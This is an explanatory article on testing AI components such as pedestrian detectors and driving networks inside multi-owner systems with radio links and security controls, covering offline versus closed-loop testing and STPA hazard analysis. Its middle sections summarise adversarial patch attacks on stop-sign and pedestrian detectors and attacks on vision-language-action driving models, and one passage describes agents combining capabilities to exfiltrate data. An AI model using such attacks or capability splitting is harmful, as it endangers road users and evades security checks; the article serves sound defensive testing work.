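# Testing AI Functions Within Larger Systems That Include Communication Networks and Cybersecurity

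## The AI function and the systems around it

An AI function is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the software that feeds the model and uses its output. Examples include object detectors, machine controllers and planning agents. Most of them depend on equipment that someone else runs. A detector receives images and sends results over a network, and security mechanisms along the way check, encrypt, delay or discard the traffic. When the machines at the two ends belong to different organisations, the arrangement is a system of systems, which is a set of independently run and managed systems that together perform a task none does alone. Each system in the set is called a constituent system.

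In one example, parked vans at a road junction hide part of the pavement from approaching cars, and a city camera on a pole covers the hidden part. The camera sends video to a computer in a roadside cabinet, where an AI function, a pedestrian detector, searches each frame for people stepping into the road. When the detector finds one, the computer writes a short warning with the person's position and the time, signs it digitally and broadcasts it by radio. A car receives the warning, checks the signature and passes the warning to its driving software, which may brake. All of this has to finish while the car still has room to stop, so each step gets a share of the available time.

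The city runs the camera and the cabinet. It bought the camera years ago to count traffic and still uses it for that. A carmaker wrote the car's software, and a private owner drives the car. Another organisation issues the digital certificates that let a car tell genuine roadside senders from impostors.

### No single owner, no frozen version

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) set the two criteria that engineers still use. Operational independence means that the components can do useful work when separated. Managerial independence means that they actually operate for their own purposes, under their own management, even while connected. The junction meets both criteria and resembles one of Maier's examples, in which privately bought cars exchange messages with roadside transmitters while public agencies control the roads. The International Space Station meets them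 only in part. National agencies built its modules fairly independently, but the modules can do little when separated, and when Maier wrote, only one component, a Russian one, would keep the rest in orbit.

Many texts add emergent behaviour, geographic distribution and evolutionary development to the two kinds of independence, and present all five as Maier's criteria. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, calls the five "characteristics (not criteria)" and keeps the two kinds of independence as the test. Maier argued against using distance to define systems of systems, because an air defence network under one strong command is a single system whether it fits on one ship or covers hundreds of square miles. He accepted that distance dominates the technical design when components must respond to each other very quickly, as they must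 at the junction.

All five characteristics make tests harder to plan. Because of managerial independence, no single owner can order the city, the carmaker and the certificate issuer into a joint trial, and SEBoK notes that there may be neither funding nor authority for testing the whole. Evolutionary development means the configuration keeps changing, as each owner releases new versions to suit its own customers. By the time a trial ends, the carmaker may have shipped different braking software, and the result then describes a combination that is no longer on the road. Operational independence allows constituents to leave, and sometimes they will, so tests must also cover configurations with parts missing. For example, the car has to drive sensibly past a cabinet that has stopped working.

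Emergent behaviour appears only when the parts interact. For example, several cars might brake for the same warning and form a queue that hides the next pedestrian from the camera, which no test of a single car would reveal. Geographic distribution rules out a complete test on one bench, because a laboratory can hold the cabinet's computer and the car's, but not the street, its buildings and all the other radio traffic. SEBoK concludes that often the only good measure of performance comes from data on actual operations, or from estimates based on modelling and simulation. Relying on operational data is a problem for a safety function, because people have already taken the risk by the time the data arrives.

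How awkward this is depends on who can give orders. SEBoK distinguishes four types of system of systems. In a directed one, a central manager can normally direct the constituent systems. An acknowledged one has a manager and resources for the whole, but the owners of the constituent systems keep their own goals and budgets. In a collaborative one, the owners take part more or less voluntarily, and a virtual one lacks even an agreed purpose. (*Addressing Security Properties in Systems of Systems*, by Olivero, Bertolino and colleagues, swaps the meanings of "acknowledged" and "collaborative".) The junction is collaborative in SEBoK's sense. Maier warned that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that does not reliably happen. A validation plan that needs the carmaker to hand over its braking logs every evening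 makes this mistake unless a contract requires the carmaker to do so.

### Verification, validation and the kinds of test

Verification checks a system against a written specification. Validation gathers evidence that the system does what its users need in real conditions. The cabinet could pass verification by sending every warning within the specified time, but the junction could still fail validation because the specification left out crowded radio channels.

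Engineers commonly follow a "Vee" model, in which they write requirements from the whole system down to its parts and design a matching test at each level, then build and test from the parts back up to the whole. In *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) looked at how well this model suits a network of satellites with AI on board and found that several of its assumptions do not hold. Nobody can list in advance every condition the satellites will meet, different combinations of satellites can fulfil the same requirement, and the software may go on learning after launch. Lanus and colleagues therefore keep the Vee up to deployment and add testing throughout operation. They give an example of an interaction failure in which a sensor and off-the-shelf control software each work alone but may crash together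 because the software was not designed for the range of values the sensor produces.

An isolated test runs the AI function alone on prepared inputs, without the real network, security controls or downstream systems. For example, a tester might run the pedestrian detector on a folder of labelled photographs. Tests also differ in whether the AI function's outputs affect its later inputs. In an open-loop test they do not, as when a tester replays recorded video and the next frame is the same whatever the detector reports. In a closed-loop test they do. For example, a warning makes a car brake, the car stops somewhere else, and the camera records a different scene. Feedback can also run through the network, because more detections put more warnings on the same radio channel and each warning waits longer.

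A system-level failure is a breach of a requirement on the whole system, such as a collision or a lost service. A wrong model output need not cause one. The detector can miss a pedestrian in one frame and find the same person in the next, with no harm done. A car can also hit someone when the detector is right in every frame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for classifiers, treats claims about safe component performance without a context of use as "merely technical artifice". That goes rather far, since a detector that cannot find pedestrians will make the junction fail whatever surrounds it. But the paper is right that safety claims belong at the system level, because requirements about people and cars apply to the junction, while a score measures only the detector.

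### What the network and the security controls do to the AI function

A communication layer carries data between machines, usually in small packets. On the Internet, as Maier describes it, each packet travels separately, and each routing machine picks the next step from its own estimate of the network's state, which may be incomplete. This leads to the usual faults, in which packets wait in queues, are dropped when a queue overflows, or arrive out of order after taking different paths. Radio links add interference and competition for the channel. Packet loss is the share of messages that never arrive, and it is called bursty when losses come in runs.

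Maier also explains why such a network offers few guarantees about delay. Developers could build Internet telephony without asking anyone's permission, but they could not guarantee call quality because the underlying protocols did not limit delay and errors at the same time. The older telephone network could guarantee quality, but it required strict central control. Systems with many owners tend to use networks without that control.

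A security layer protects the traffic and the machines. It authenticates messages, which means it checks who sent them and that nobody has altered them. It also encrypts messages so that outsiders cannot read them, filters out traffic that breaks a rule, and blocks senders that look hostile. Such mechanisms are called security controls.

Both layers affect the AI function's inputs, its timing and what happens to its outputs. If the link between the camera and the cabinet loses packets, the detector gets frames with missing blocks, or no frame at all, and its training images may not have included anything similar. A filter that removes part of a data stream can do the same damage even when it works as designed.

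Correct data can still arrive late or out of order. Data age is the time between a sensor taking a measurement and a system using it, during which the pedestrian keeps moving. Queues in the video link, signing, waiting for the radio channel and checking the signature all add to data age. Reordering is worse, because if an old position arrives after a newer one, software that treats the last position received as the current one will place the pedestrian back on the kerb.

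A correct warning can also arrive on time and have no effect. The car discards the warning if the certificate has expired, if the car's clock and the cabinet's differ by too much, or if a burst of genuine warnings exceeds a limit meant to stop floods of fake ones. Each of these failures would appear as a success in the detector's own log. Conversely, someone with a stolen signing key can make cars brake for a pedestrian no detector found. The car's fallback, which is what it does when a warning is missing or untrusted, also needs testing.

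The layers around the AI function may also contain AI. *A System-of-Systems Approach to Cyber Security and Resilience* (Sharkov, 2017) describes security monitoring systems that often change the settings of the systems they monitor, and a further level of AI-based monitors above them that look for anomalous behaviour. Lanus and colleagues likewise count intrusion detection as part of the satellite system, with attack signatures that need updating after launch. At the junction, the intrusion detector and the pedestrian detector could be AI functions with separate owners. A false alarm from the intrusion detector could then cut off a cabinet whose pedestrian detector is working perfectly, an event that a test with fixed security settings would never produce.

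### Why secure parts can make an insecure whole

Certifying each constituent as secure does not establish that the whole system is secure. *The Cascade Vulnerability Problem for Open Distributed Systems* (Gritzalis, Katsikas and Spinellis, 1997) reviews a counterexample with only two computers. Host A holds top-secret and secret data, and all its users have at least secret clearance. Host B holds secret and confidential data, and its users have at least confidential clearance. Evaluators accept each host for its own two levels. An administrator then joins the hosts with a secure link that carries only secret data. An attacker who defeats A's protection can relabel a top-secret file as secret, send it across the link, and relabel it on B as confidential. The file has then gone from top secret to confidential, a three-level range that neither evaluation covered. On the American rating scale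 of the time, the joined system needed a B3 rating, although the lower B1 or B2 had been enough for the separate hosts.

The attacker has to break two hosts, but it is not obvious how much protection that adds. If the two break-ins are independent, their probabilities multiply, and Gritzalis and colleagues cite a 1989 result that two B2 hosts in a row resist attack about as well as one B3 host, or better. The standard analysis more cautiously assumes that an attacker who can break one host can easily break any other with an equal or lower rating. That assumption is probably closer to the truth where many devices run the same software libraries.

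Connecting machines can leak a secret without a break-in, even if none of them could leak it alone. *Lecture #16* (Bishop, 2009) describes three such machines. Hughie reads secret bits and has no output, while Louie and Dewey write to a public channel and have no input. Louie and Dewey are then each connected to Hughie through a buffer that holds one message, and a sender must wait while its buffer is full. Louie sends two messages and then publishes a 0; Dewey sends two and then publishes a 1. Hughie empties Louie's buffer when the secret bit is 0 and Dewey's when it is 1. Only the machine whose buffer is emptied can send its second message and publish, so the published digit is the secret bit. The leak depends entirely on senders having to wait, which is ordinary on a network link.

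Practical tools have the same problem. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each satisfy the secrecy condition that several program-checking tools enforce and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

Security properties proved for the parts of a system sometimes hold for the whole. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) classifies the known results: some secrecy properties survive any composition, others survive if engineers restrict how the parts connect, and a few hold for the whole without having been proved for the parts. The paper also explains why secrecy is harder than ordinary correctness. A rule such as "the car never acts on an unsigned warning" concerns one run of the system at a time, and general theories exist for combining such rules. An observer can learn a secret,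 however, whenever the runs with one secret look different from the runs with another, so secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs and a tester cannot establish it by reading logs one by one.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar result about the capabilities of AI agents. If a forbidden action needs two capabilities, such as reading a password file and sending data outside the company, an agent with only one of them is harmless, but two agents with one each can carry out the action together. Spera concedes that security researchers have known this pattern for decades. The paper's more informative finding is that 42.6% of 900 recorded task sequences from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities together. This figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often they lead to harm.

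Olivero and colleagues conclude that testing the security of a system of systems must include the communication among its constituents. They list four general threats: a constituent fails, someone impersonates a constituent, a channel fails, or a channel becomes infected. Pooling data creates a further threat, because pieces of information that mean little separately can reveal something valuable together. NIST, the US standards institute, also warns in its 2022 guidance on engineering trustworthy secure systems that reusing a component in a new environment may violate the assumptions on which people judged it trustworthy. For example, the city may reasonably have approved its camera when it only counted traffic and someone who tampered with the video could only spoil a statistic, but that person can now stop cars.

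## What isolated tests miss and what they still show

A detector's test score has the same weakness as the city's approval of its camera, because it holds only for the conditions in which someone obtained it. A formula shows how much those conditions matter. Let c stand for an operating condition, such as "frames arrive whole and on time", and choose the conditions so that exactly one of them holds at any moment. Then:

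P(system failure) = Σ P(c) × P(system failure | c)

In words: for each condition, multiply how often it occurs by how often the system fails in it, then add up the results.

An isolated test of the pedestrian detector can inform the failure probability only for conditions that appear in its images. How often each condition occurs at the junction depends largely on the video link, the radio channel and the security controls. These layers also create conditions that no labelled photograph represents. Here is the calculation with invented figures, where failure means that a car gets no usable warning in time:

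| Condition | Share of time | Failure rate within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames and warnings arrive intact and on time | 96% | 0.5% | 0.48% |
| Packet loss damages the frames | 3% | 20% | 0.60% |
| Cars reject the cabinet's certificate | 1% | 100% | 1.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.08% |

A tester using clean photographs would report a miss rate of 0.5%, about a quarter of the true figure. If the city bought a detector with half as many misses on clean frames, the total would fall only to 1.84%, while renewing certificates on time would reduce it far more.

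Real systems are more complicated than the table, partly because in a closed loop the detector's output changes how often each condition occurs. An isolated test also counts wrong outputs rather than system failures, so its score can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Experiments on driving software have found both.

### Small errors that add up

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of two neural networks that take images from a dashboard camera and output a steering angle. The networks come from a 2016 public competition and are now dated, but the way they failed is still relevant. In the isolated, open-loop test (offline), each network received a fixed sequence of simulated images, and the researchers averaged its error against the correct angle. In the closed-loop test (online), each network steered a simulated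 car along the same road, and the researchers recorded how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

The pass marks, an average error of 2.5° offline and a departure of about one metre online, were meant to match. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 22 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time, and pointing 2.5° off course for that long puts it about one metre to the side.

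Across 50 random scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, the offline and online tests disagreed in 44% of cases for one network and 34% for the other. In every disagreement the network passed offline and failed online. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) added a third network and used 90 scenarios. The tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of them for the three networks. The network again passed offline and failed online in all but two of these disagreements, both borderline runs in which the road was too short for the car to drift past the limit.

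In one scenario the network's steering error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. The offline test could not have revealed this, because each image shows the road from the correct position, regardless of the angle the network gave for the previous image. In the closed loop, a small error moves the car slightly out of position, so the next image shows the road from the wrong place, and the next error adds to the last.

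Across the three networks in the 2021 study, 74 of the 76 runs with a large offline error also failed online. But the networks failed 224 of all 270 online runs, so a run picked at random already had an 83% chance of failing. A large offline error raised that chance to 97%, while an offline pass lowered it only to 77%, so passing offline was weak evidence that a run would succeed online.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which offline tests could replace online ones. They ran more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and used an algorithm to learn rules for when the two results agree. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between neural networks. On curved roads, the two tests almost always disagreed for one network but agreed slightly more often than not for another, because that network steered badly on curves in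 both tests. A tester therefore cannot assume that the conditions in which offline testing is enough for one model will be the same for another.

### Newer scores predict driving better, on thin evidence

Benchmark designers have since moved from raw steering or position errors to scores that reflect safety. NAVSIM is a benchmark built on recorded drives. The driving software produces a four-second plan from real sensor data, and the benchmark scores the plan for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the software plans. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in which the software drives 220 short routes in a simulator and other road users react to it.

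Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. They compared the scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the systems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. NAVSIM's aggregate score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. Its progress sub-score had a correlation of 0.83, and its collision sub-score only 0.45. The older measure, distance from the path a human driver took, had no reliable relation to the driving score. The system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score of the seven compared.

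The NAVSIM correlations were calculated from eight systems. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the aggregate score and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision sub-score, so the data do not firmly establish that the aggregate is the better predictor. The collision sub-scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely separate the systems. The systems also differ in sensors and training data, and a single system's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run.

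Some rankings changed between the two tests. SafeDrive, which had the best collision sub-score of the eight planners, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in the closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which the closed-loop benchmark penalises as slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because two planners with lower progress scores finished ahead of SafeDrive and, by the researchers' own description, the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately from the driving score. It is easier to accept their more general point that a planner that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

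A correlation of 0.90 is still useful for choosing among planners, but not for judging whether any of them is good enough. SparseDriveV2, which had the best driving score, had a collision sub-score of 98.5 but completed only 70% of the closed-loop routes without an infraction.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such disagreements to how the tests are structured. Open-loop tests put the software only in situations that a competent driver got into, and they usually leave out how other road users react. Closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and simulator that recorded data do not contain. Open-loop scores are also often too harsh, because they penalise a plan for differing from the human driver's even when it is equally safe.

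### Detector errors that the rest of the car absorbs

Security research offers the best evidence that isolated tests can exaggerate a danger. Researchers have designed many printed patches that make an object detector miss a stop sign, and have usually judged each patch by the share of video frames in which it works. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether such patches would make a car drive past the stop line.

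Researchers tested three published attacks on four detectors, in five pairings. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. Then they simulated a complete car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and discarded its sign detections at the measured rates. The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, and the best reached 71%, but none caused a stop-sign violation in the simulation.

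The main reason was the tracker, which is software that links detections from one frame to the next and keeps an object on its list through short gaps. A typical tracker deletes an object only after several misses in a row. If the limit is six frames and each miss is independent, a detector that misses 60% of frames will miss six given frames in a row about 5% of the time, while one that misses 90% will do so about 53% of the time. The attack therefore has to work very consistently before the car reaches the last point at which it can brake. The published attacks were weak at that distance. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and in one pairing the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

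The 71% figure was also misleading for a simpler reason. It is an average over all distances, including those beyond 20 metres, where that detector could not find an unaltered sign either. Averaging the paper's measurements for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a miss rate of about 66%, so most of the attack's apparent success was due to the detector's ordinary short range.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which missing the sign affects the car's braking. They also trained the patches on sign sizes in the proportions that a camera records as it approaches a sign. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against one detector at 35 mph, violations went from none to every run, although the overall miss rate rose only from 41% to 62%. A tester who looked only at the detector's miss rate would have seen a moderate change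 and not known that the car no longer stopped.

The rest of the system cannot be relied on to compensate for a detector's weaknesses. When the simulated car braked more gently, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A patterned T-shirt, an existing attack on pedestrian detection, caused collisions in about 47% of runs without being redesigned. The simulation also discarded detections at random in each frame. If real misses cluster in consecutive frames, trackers will delete objects sooner than this test suggests.

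In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in autonomous driving and found that 74.6% of the attacks and defences in them had been tested only at the component level. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4% had a system-level test. Earlier reviews found system-level tests in 100% of attack studies on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition. Shen and colleagues also simulated three stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. All three were highly effective against the detector at close range, but two never caused a violation and the third did so only at 10 mph.

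*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could be stored. This design should also make it easier to get a car to react to a sign that does not exist, since one false detection may be enough. A review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), found little research on why some attacks on models never cause system failures.

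Newer driving software may offer less protection against attacks. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on end-to-end systems, which use one trained model to turn sensor data into driving decisions. *ReasonBreak* (2026) ran such tests on two models that combine vision, language and action. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of closed-loop trials against the older model and 48% against its successor. Attempts to stop the models' reasoning altogether did not succeed in the closed loop. The type of attack therefore still matters, but the zero success rates from the stop-sign and tracker tests do not carry over to these models.

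### Rejecting bad models and finding faults

Isolated tests are worth running because they are quick. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate a single scenario, and a detector can process a large folder of images in that time. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares tests of a model alone to unit tests in ordinary software, which check one piece of code before programmers combine it with others. It says that engineers use isolated tests to reveal inadequately trained models.

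*DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving models in open-loop and closed-loop tests. The model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in the closed loop, but the model with the smallest error did not drive best. This suggests using the isolated, open-loop test to remove clear failures and the closed-loop test to choose among the remaining models.

An isolated test can rule out bad systems only if its data are hard enough. Wang, Jiang and colleagues recall an earlier finding that a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no picture of the road, matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. A test that such a network can pass will reject few bad systems. The pass mark also needs care, given what happened with the stop signs. A city that rejects a pedestrian detector for its poor average over all distances may be discarding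 one that works well over the stretch of pavement the camera has to cover. It is better to base the pass mark on misses that would leave the car too little room to stop.

Isolated tests are probably safer for comparing versions of the same model than for comparing different designs. A team at Waymo, the self-driving company, found that within one family of models, the open-loop error and the closed-loop failure rate fall together in a regular way as data and computing power increase. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, who report the result, add that the relationship does not hold between families.

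Isolated tests also help explain failures. Suppose a car does not brake for a dummy pedestrian in a closed-loop trial at the junction. The trial alone shows only that the car failed to brake, but if the team saved the frames at both the camera and the cabinet, it can run the detector alone on each set. If the detector finds the dummy in the camera's frames but not in those from the cabinet, the video link is the likely cause. If it finds the dummy in both sets, the fault lies after the detector's input, perhaps in the cabinet's timing, the radio or the car's checks. If it misses the dummy in both, more training images may help. Isolated results can also guide the choice of closed-loop trials, as in compositional falsification, which searches for inputs that the model gets wrong and then checks which of them break the whole system.

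### Whether better component metrics would be enough

A developer might accept all this but blame the metrics. If average error is a poor predictor of driving performance, researchers could design a score that gives more weight to the errors that matter for driving, which would make the expensive tests unnecessary.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores an object detector by how much its errors change the plan of the driving software that uses it. People with no special training agreed with this score more often than with the usual ones. However, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that the usual detection scores correlated strongly with closed-loop driving performance and predicted it better than the planner-centric approach did. The planner-centric approach had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving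 score. This is the best evidence for the developer's side, since it suggests that a good ordinary metric may be enough to rank detectors. But every experiment in that study used the same planner, and the paper warns that other planners might depend on different information about the objects.

That limitation is serious at the junction, where the city has no say over the cars' planners. A score designed around one planner would need to be revised for each new version of the software.

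A better metric also leaves most of the formula unchanged. It can improve the estimate of how often the system fails on the kinds of frames in the test set, but not the estimates of how often the video link will damage frames or how old a warning will be when a car receives it, because these are not properties of the detector. In the invented figures for the junction, even a detector that never missed anyone in a clean frame would leave a failure rate of 1.6%. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises a detector for missing objects the car could collide with, but says that a good score does not guarantee a safe system, since prediction and planning matter equally. *EPSM* (2025), which scores the detection of objects and lanes together, contains the same warning.

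## Mapping the interactions and setting limits for the whole system

A failure calculation includes damaged frames and expired certificates only if somebody has thought of them, and a planner who lists faults from memory will mostly list familiar ones. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, instead starts from unacceptable outcomes and works back to the commands and data that could cause them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

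### Outcomes first, then the diagram

In STPA, a loss is harm to anything that stakeholders value. Losses at the junction might include injury to a person, damage to a vehicle, a blocked road and a leak of the street video. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. One hazard is that a car can no longer stop before reaching a person in the road. Another is that a car brakes hard when its path is clear, which harms nobody on an empty street but may cause a crash if another car is close behind.

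Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about ten hazards and to describe them without naming components. "Radio failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who lists it at this stage may overlook other causes. Inverting a hazard gives a requirement for the whole system, for example that a car must stop before reaching anyone who steps out at least 35 metres ahead.

The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. The handbook recommends including whatever the designers have some control over, but the city has no control over the cars at the junction. Both hazards involve a moving car, so it is better to include the cars and mark who controls what than to analyse only the city's camera and cabinet. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes an analysis of software that steers and brakes a car partly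 on the basis of messages from other vehicles. The analysts held workshops with the development team, and the lead architect checked their work between workshops. The junction's architects work for different organisations, so the city should at least send each of them the diagram to correct.

That diagram, the control structure, has a box for everything that makes decisions. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. At the junction, the certificate issuer can authorise the cabinet or withdraw its authority, the cabinet sends warnings to cars, and each car's driving software commands its brakes. No arrow runs from the cars back to the cabinet, so the cabinet cannot detect when no car is receiving its warnings. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram can expose gaps like this one.

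In STPA, the cabinet's warning to a car can count as a command even though the cabinet cannot force the car to brake, because a command need not be obeyed. The handbook adds that confusing commands with feedback rarely changes the results, because analysts also look for missing and delayed feedback in a later step.

The first version of the diagram leaves out the network. In the handbook's example, one arrow represents a pilot's command to a drone, although the command passes through an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. This keeps the early analysis manageable, but a common mistake is to plan the tests as if the arrow were a perfect connection. Before planning tests, the city needs to add to the diagram every element between the camera and the brakes. These include the video encoder, the cabinet's firewall, the signing module, the radio and its queue, and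 the car's checks on signatures, certificates, clocks and message rates.

### Four ways a warning can be unsafe

The third step takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities and state that no others exist. Applied to the pedestrian warning, they are:

| Kind | Unsafe warning |
|---|---|
| Absent | The cabinet sends no warning while a person is in the road and a car is approaching |
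| Wrongly given | The cabinet sends a warning while the road is empty, or gives the wrong position |
| Mistimed | The cabinet sends the warning too late for the car to stop, or sends an old position after a newer one |
| Wrong duration | The warnings stop while the person is still in the road, or continue after the person has left |

The last kind applies only to commands that continue over time. A single radio message doesn't continue, but the cabinet's warning does, because the cabinet repeats it ten times a second for as long as the detector finds someone. If a pedestrian crouches to pick up a dropped bag and the detector loses them, the warnings stop, and a car that had begun to slow down may speed up again. A test on separate photographs would record this as an ordinary missed detection.

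Each entry has to describe the real situation, not the software's output. "The cabinet sends no warning when the detector finds nobody" would be a poor entry because it mixes the unsafe behaviour with one of its causes and hides the other causes.

### Accidents and attacks

The fourth step is to identify why the cabinet might behave unsafely and why a correct warning might have no effect. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage on landing because the wheel-speed signal briefly reads zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the brake controller treats the aircraft as already stopped. Frozen video could cause a similar failure at the junction if the cabinet kept analysing the last frame it received, which showed an empty road. Even when the cabinet works correctly, the radio may lose the warning, the car may reject it, or the brakes may respond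 slowly.

Trained models make this step harder because a neural network has no written rules that an analyst can check for mistakes. *RL-STPA* (2026), on controllers trained by trial and error, says that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones. For the pedestrian detector, a practical substitute is to list the conditions that might cause a miss, such as glare, a small figure or missing blocks in the image, and give the list to the testers.

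*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented a security extension called STPA-Sec. The first three steps stay the same. In the fourth, the analyst also asks how someone could deliberately cause each scenario by faking, altering, blocking or reading a message. Frozen video may come from a faulty encoder or from an intruder who replays an old recording. A late warning may result from a busy radio channel or from a jammer. The car has the same distance to stop in either case, so the city can set the time limit before it knows who might attack. However, the city should not assume that attacks will be as rare as faults, because an attacker can choose a moment when someone is crossing.

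*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the extension for leaving out security problems that are not safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality, and proposes a version that follows the data. Analysts can partly solve this by listing an information leak as a loss, which the handbook allows. But a diagram of commands and feedback does not show where copies of the street video go. The city therefore needs a second diagram, showing the data paths, including the feed that it still uses to count traffic.

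### Starting from broken parts instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older and works in the opposite direction. Engineers divide the system into parts, list how each part can fail, and trace the effects up to the whole system. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

At the junction, FMEA would quickly find a dirty lens or a dead transmitter. It is weaker at finding hazards that arise when every part works as designed. The handbook describes a car ferry service in Washington state that came to a standstill because a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, including cars being carried by the ferries. Likewise, a car that rejects genuine warnings because they exceed its limit on message rates has no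 broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) makes the same point about AI, which can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21. FMEA missed 11 of the hazards that STPA found, and STPA missed 8 of those that FMEA found. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for lost and delayed communication. Different researchers carried out the two analyses, so some of the differences may be due to the researchers rather than the methods.

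Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that STPA found everything the older methods found in every comparison. The two sources also disagree about effort. The handbook says STPA takes much less effort than the traditional methods, while VDA's *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), a risk-analysis guide from the German car industry association, says STPA takes much longer to document. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. For a system of systems, it seems sensible to start with STPA, because so many of the dangers come from interactions between the parts, and then run FMEA on the equipment whose failure would matter most. VDA also recommends adding FMEA when a team needs risk numbers.

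### The time budget

STPA shows that a late warning is dangerous, but it doesn't determine the longest safe delay. Many of the example constraints in the handbook leave the time limit blank, as in "within TBD seconds after touchdown". For the junction, the city can work out the limit from the distance a car needs to stop. The figures here are illustrative.

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is 35 metres away, the car can travel another 16.25 metres before braking must begin. At 15 m/s that takes 1,083 milliseconds (ms), and the following steps have to fit into it:

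| Step | Time allowed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next video frame | 100 ms | City |
| Bring the frame to the cabinet and run the detector (inference) | 100 ms | City |
| Sign the warning | 10 ms | City |
| Send it by radio | 50 ms | City, but other users share the channel |
| Check the signature | 10 ms | Carmaker |
| Combine the warning with the car's own sensor data and plan a response | 150 ms | Carmaker |
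| Brakes take hold | 250 ms | Carmaker |
| Total | 670 ms | |

This leaves a margin of 413 ms. The cabinet sends ten warnings a second, so each lost warning adds 100 ms of delay. After four losses in a row, the delay is 400 ms and the car stops about 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian. After five, the car brakes 87 ms too late and reaches the pedestrian at about 4 m/s (14 km/h).

A frame in which the detector misses the pedestrian also costs 100 ms, and so does a genuine warning that the car rejects. All three causes therefore share the same allowance of four. If the city, the radio supplier and the carmaker each tested for "no more than four failures in a row", all of them could pass and the car could still wait through twelve. The limits have to include a shared one:

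- The camera captures a frame at least every 100 ms, and the cabinet signs any resulting warning within 110 ms of capture.
- The warning reaches the car within 50 ms of signing. Testers count a later one as lost.
- The car's brakes take hold within 410 ms of the warning's arrival.
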